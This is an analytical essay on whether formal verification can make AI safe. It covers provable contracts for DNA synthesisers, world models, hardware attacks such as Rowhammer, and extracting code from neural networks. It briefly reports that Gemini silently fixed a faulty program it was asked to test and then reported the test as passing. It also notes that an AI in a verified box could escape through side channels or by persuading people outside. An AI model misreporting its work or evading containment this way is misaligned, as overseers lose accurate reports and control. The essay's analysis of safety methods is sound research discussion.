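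Even PDF, which has a published standard and many working readers, has been hard to specify. Users blame the reader when a file won't open, so every reader tries to repair malformed files, and each does it differently. Galois spent several years on a formal specification with the industry body that maintains the standard, but the result neither matched what real readers do nor defined what they should do. If proofs become easy to produce, Galois expects people to verify every compiler and microkernel quickly and then get stuck.

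The successes of 2026 fit that forecast. Almost all of them are in cryptography, secure communication or compilers, so they show that proofs have become easier to produce but are little evidence of whether people can write specifications for ordinary software. Kleppmann's claim that specifications are much easier to write than proofs is convincing for seL4 but doubtful for PDF.

Even a clear specification can mislead. *Lies, Damned Lies and Proofs* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several ways to prove the wrong thing. A definition may contain an assumption that makes the theorem trivial, or a model may simplify the program and prove the simpler version correct. When the post's authors asked an early version of Gemini to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program, it fixed the program, then reported that the test had passed. They still work on verification, and think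 progress depends mainly on better ways to find out and check what people want, along with proof checkers that are harder to fool.

One reply to Galois is that a useful specification can be narrow. Galois itself gives the example of memory safety, which takes one sentence to state for any program and which the Rust compiler already enforces in ordinary Rust code without the programmer having to write a specification. Jane Street similarly wants to make formal methods as pervasive as type systems. Guarantees like these could spread widely because each new program takes so little extra work. But they also leave a lot out. Philipp's SSH code, for example, was free of run-time errors and still derived the wrong keys.

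Another reply is that models can help people write fuller specifications. They can draft a specification from a description, translate it back into plain language and generate cases where it gives a surprising answer. Kleppmann thinks the risk of losing something in translation is manageable. Such help would speed up Galois's conversations with its clients, but the client would still have to decide what the system should do.

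Organisations may also be slow to adopt verified code even when it exists. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* says AI may not remove this barrier for some time, and suggests that cautious funders back widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for adoption. A single library can reach many people this way, since Signal alone has an estimated 218 million downloads. Verified code could then run on a large share of the world's phones while few developers verify anything themselves. Loughridge and her coauthors imagined much wider use, with verification as a routine compiler step.

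## The arguments: would verified code make powerful AI safe?

Verified code can make it much harder for an AI, or a person using one, to break into computers and the machines they control, but it cannot by itself establish that a powerful AI will do no harm. A proof applies only to a mathematical description of the world, and nobody has a good enough description for many of the harms people fear most.

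### The case for proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate their plan with a terrorist group that wants to release a deadly virus. The group uses an AI to design the virus, hires a laboratory to make its DNA, and spreads the virus with drones. Under the plan, the attack would fail at every stage for lack of a proof. The design program would not produce a virus unless the virus was provably safe for humans, computer chips would not run uncertified AI, and the DNA synthesiser, the machine that builds DNA to order, would not start without a proof of safety.

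The barrier at the synthesiser would be a "provable contract", secure hardware that checks each request against a formal specification before the machine acts. A customer would submit a sequence with a proof that it meets the specification, and a short program would check the proof. It would not matter whether an honest biologist or a hostile AI had written the proof. A "meta-contract" would govern changes to the rules, for example by setting out how people vote on them. The hardware would erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it.

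The argument for building all this has four steps:

1. No AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.
2. If a system's safety has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
4. People therefore need systems whose safety they can prove, running on hardware that checks the proofs.

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe even if no one has written down the proof. But people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. They think proof is worth a great deal of inconvenience and expense, and ask whether human survival might justify spending $1 trillion or even $50 trillion.

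### What Gödel's theorem establishes

The second step rests on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which applies to axioms written in first-order logic, the standard language of "and", "not" and "for all". A model of the axioms is any structure in which they are all true. According to the theorem, any statement that is true in every model has a proof from the axioms. So if a statement has no proof, it is false in at least one model.

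The step works for a program on a computer with finite memory, because the axioms can describe every state of the machine and every move between states. A violation in the model is therefore also a violation by the program. Gödel's theorem isn't needed here, because a list of every state the program can reach would either prove it safe or expose the flaw.

However, the list may be impossibly long. One kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. A proof may therefore exist that nobody can find, so engineers who fail to find one do not know whether their system has a flaw.

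A bigger difficulty arises when the axioms have to describe biology. Suppose the synthesiser must never make a sequence that harms people, and the axioms leave open whether a certain sequence does. The sequence is deadly in some models of the axioms and harmless in others, so its safety can't be proved from them. The theorem guarantees a violation in one of those models, but the real sequence may be harmless.

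Now suppose the axioms wrongly classify a deadly sequence as harmless. The customer can supply a valid proof that the sequence is harmless, and the machine will make the sequence. In both cases the logic is sound, but the conclusion holds in the real world only as far as the axioms are accurate.

### Can anyone model what DNA does?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose coauthors include Tegmark and Omohundro, made this dependence explicit. Its approach has three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. DafnyBench and the vericoding benchmark measure progress on the verifier's task.

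Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular tool for testing Python programs, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time working out specific threats and what would stop them. He said the proposal that synthesisers prove their DNA safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

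Other critics add that even with perfect laws of biology, a prediction would need data about the bodies involved. In 2024 researchers published a detailed map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and it took up 1.4 petabytes. Whether a virus causes a disaster also depends on how people behave, which is even harder to model.

One reply is that these critics attack a stronger claim than the agenda needs. A synthesiser could guarantee several different things, and some are much easier to prove than others.

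| Guarantee | Who proposed it | What the proof must describe | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine never makes certain listed pathogens | Dalrymple and colleagues, as an early, practical goal | The machine and the list | Someone orders a dangerous sequence that is not on the list |
| The risk of harmful use stays below a set limit | Dalrymple and colleagues, as a worked example | How molecular structure relates to disease | The biological model is wrong |
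| The machine makes only what is provably safe | Tegmark and Omohundro | Human bodies, and how people might use the product | The model leaves out a way to cause harm |

The reply works for the first row, because comparing an order with a list doesn't require simulating a human body. But the second row comes from the same paper, so the critics did not invent the ambitious version. The narrow guarantee also fails to stop the attack that Tegmark and Omohundro described, in which terrorists use AI to design their virus, because a new virus may not resemble anything on the list.

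Dalrymple and colleagues also defend the broader guarantees, arguing that a world model can be cautious instead of complete. Where human behaviour is unpredictable, for example, the model can allow a range of behaviours, and the proof must then hold for all of them. A cautious synthesiser would reject any sequence whose effects were uncertain, which could be very safe but would also block a lot of legitimate research.

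Another of their proposals is to include the model's own unreliability in the calculation. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If each order to the synthesiser counts as a step and ε is one in a million, the machine will process 1,000 orders safely with a probability of at least 99.9%. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37%.

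But someone has to estimate ε, which requires the kind of evidence Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to avoid relying on. Attackers also look for sequences the model gets wrong rather than choosing at random, so the estimate has to hold for the worst order anyone could place.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, then accurate models of the world must be possible. They underestimate the defender's task, because an attacker needs only one dangerous virus and can test candidates in a laboratory, while the synthesiser's model has to be right about every sequence it approves.

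Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model these are at least written down, so regulators and outside experts can challenge them. This is a good defence of world models, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that proof provides a certainty about the world that other methods lack.

Defenders of the agenda also point out that engineers build safe bridges using approximate models. A proof checker could confirm that a bridge designed by an AI follows the engineers' rules. But those rules are meant for designers who want the bridge to stand. A hostile designer could search for a bridge that follows every rule and still collapses, and the "only path" argument assumes that kind of adversary.

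### Does the machine match the proof?

A correct proof applies to a design, so users also have to know that their machine matches that design. A manufacturer could have added a hidden circuit, or an intruder could have replaced the part that checks the proofs. Anyone can check a proof without trusting its author, but checking the machine requires inspections and control over who has access to it.

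Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. The well-known Rowhammer attack shows how this can happen. A program accesses the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits change in neighbouring rows. Every instruction may be legal, but the attack violates the usual assumption in software proofs that memory keeps its contents.

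Tegmark and Omohundro anticipated such attacks. In his 2023 talk, Tegmark said that harm should be impossible according to the laws of physics. In their paper, they suggest fitting devices with sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic fields, and ideally proving that these would detect every physically possible attack. They list this among the problems still to solve. They concede that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device, and that parts designed to self-destruct would give attackers another way to disable machines.

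The protection would also have to be almost universal. Terrorists could use an old synthesiser with no proof checker, or build one. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for global standards on what powerful hardware may run, which would require political agreement as well as engineering.

### From neural networks to ordinary code

The successes described so far concern ordinary programs, but the most powerful AI systems are neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Researchers could simplify the task by treating the model's rounded numbers as exact, but then their conclusions would not apply to the model that actually runs.

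The agenda has two ways around this. The first is to leave the network as it is and check only its proposed actions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this works even if nobody understands the network, because the verifier has to approve every output. This avoids the objection about size but still requires a world model. For example, a verifier that approves DNA sequences needs a model that predicts which ones are dangerous.

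The second is to replace the network with code extracted from it, which is one way to carry out the code-writing step in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. They argue that the advantage of neural networks is in learning. A network's parameters can change by tiny amounts, so training can improve it gradually, whereas a search through all possible programs has no gradual improvements to guide it. They expect that once a network has found a good algorithm, conventional code could run it just as well.

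Loughridge helped to test this idea before DafnyBench. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented MIPS, a system that turns small trained networks into Python programs. Loughridge was a middle author and Tegmark the last. Unlike the DafnyBench preprint, the paper cites *Provably Safe Systems*, in a passage on whether interpretability can be fully automated. This makes it the closest link between Loughridge's published work and the agenda, though its subject is interpretability and its safety claims are limited to making models more trustworthy.

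MIPS uses recurrent networks, which process their input one item at a time and carry a memory forward. It searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, simplifies its parameters, and looks for a pattern in the memory. In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, the memory states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of the digit to write down and the digit to carry. MIPS could then list what the network did in each case and search for the shortest formula that gave the same results.

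The system solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo could not solve from examples. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. The tasks were simple operations on lists of 10 or 20 integers, and Michaud and colleagues left out any that their networks had not learned perfectly.

Parts of the method also quickly become impractical. To interpret a memory of b bits, MIPS tries every way of matching 2^b clusters to the possible strings of bits. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

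Researchers have since studied transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate a small transformer into a program in a language designed to mirror its operations. The first version is enormous because its size grows exponentially with the network's, so they remove every part that makes little difference to the output. For tasks such as copying a string or matching brackets, this often left a short, readable program.

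The translation method worked on networks that could handle longer inputs than those they were trained on, and failed on networks that could not. Huang and colleagues suggest that the networks it failed on rely on more tangled mechanisms that don't correspond to any simple program. They also counted a translation as faithful if it matched the network on at least 90% of inputs. The remaining mismatches need not be dangerous under the agenda, since people would deploy the program instead of the network and prove properties of the program. But the program might lose some of the abilities that made the network useful.

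In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) worked with the largest networks in these studies, language models with up to 3 billion parameters. They replaced attention heads, the components that determine how much each word draws on the others, with Python programs. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the programs to imitate examples of each head's behaviour, at a total cost of about $150. With a quarter of the heads replaced, the models' perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, rose by an average of 16% in the best case. Scores on multiple-choice questions held up until the researchers had replaced 30–40% of the heads.

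This is progress towards readable models, but the programs only reproduced where each head directs its attention. The rest of the network, including the layers that process the information the heads collect, was still neural. Some of the replaced heads also did very little. In one model, deleting heads worked as well as replacing them with programs until about a quarter were gone.

Tegmark is more optimistic about future systems. In his 2025 talk, he observed that cats cannot code, while people can put a modest fraction of what they know into programs. He conjectured that this fraction grows with intelligence, so an AI close to superintelligence would be very good at writing what it knows as verified code.

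Hayes and colleagues found a trend in the same direction. On a scale where 100% is perfect, the match between programs and heads averaged 69% for GPT-2, 74% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 79% for the 3-billion-parameter model. But these are three small models, and another AI wrote the programs, so the result does not test whether a more intelligent network can explain more of what it has learned. The high scores on vericoding do not test this either, because its tasks come with a specification.

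Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worried that a network might need roughly human-level intelligence before it could turn all its knowledge into code, and by then the dangerous system would already exist. They hoped to avoid this by having a separate AI examine the network from outside, as in the studies above.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary software will ever match machine learning at what machine learning does best. If he is right, companies will keep deploying neural networks for those tasks and will need another way to make them safe. He adds that a user can easily turn a restricted AI tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer automatically. Hardware that runs only verified code might prevent this, but that again depends on almost everyone adopting it.

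Extraction would not solve the synthesiser's problem either. Suppose a network learned to predict which DNA sequences cause disease, and researchers turned it into clear, verified code. Biologists could then read how it reached its predictions, but they would still need experiments to find out whether those predictions were right.

### Do attackers find every flaw?

The third step of the argument, that a capable adversary will find and exploit any flaw, is a forecast. Evidence from 2026 supports part of it. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the number of software vulnerabilities recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. However, the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

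AI is finding flaws much faster, while attackers still ignore nearly all of them. That counts against any claim that an unproved system will soon be successfully attacked just because it has a flaw. Still, an attacker may need only one flaw, and the number exploited roughly doubled, to about 1,400, because the total doubled while the share exploited stayed constant.

The figures also describe attackers with limited time, who choose the easiest or most profitable targets, while Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind an adversary that could examine everything. We can't tell from this evidence whether such an adversary will appear, but it suggests that, for now, proofs would help most in the widely used, exposed software that attackers target.

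### Verified code as one layer of security

By 2024 Tegmark and Omohundro had endorsed a more modest position than the "only path". With Dalrymple and other colleagues, they wrote that their approach "may not be the only route" to strong guarantees and recommended several layers of protection. They expected early successes, such as verified sensors and remote kill switches, to be useful even if the most ambitious plans failed.

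Using several safeguards is appealing partly because an attack is less likely to defeat them all. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 attacks, and their failures are independent, both fail in only one attack in 10,000. But independence is hard to achieve against an intelligent attacker, who may find one weakness that defeats both, such as a flaw in the hardware they share.

Quinn Dougherty, a coauthor of the vericoding benchmark, moved in the same direction. In late 2025 he dropped "Guaranteed Safe AI" from the title of his newsletter, which became *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025). He still likes the paper behind the old title but finds it "very scifi", and sees more value in fairly easy, uncontroversial work that would not otherwise get done. He also thinks the word "guarantee" fails to suggest the Swiss cheese model common in safety engineering, which combines layers of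 protection that each have holes in different places. He wanted to focus more directly on how formal methods can improve AI security.

Dougherty's own interest is in using verified software to limit what an AI can reach. Some of the parts already exist. For example, the company BlueRock has released the specifications and proofs of NOVA, a hypervisor, which is software that keeps separate systems on one computer from interfering with each other. This kind of protection needs a description of the computer but not of human biology.

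Dougherty warns that formal methods do not rule out side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns a secret from, for example, how much time or electricity a computation uses. If a verified box lets an AI send messages, the AI could also persuade someone outside to do what it cannot do itself.

Verified code could stop an intruder or an AI from bypassing the DNA synthesiser's login, switching off its screening or editing its list of banned sequences. Biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and laboratories would need other checks, such as finding out who their customers are, to catch dangerous orders that the list doesn't cover.
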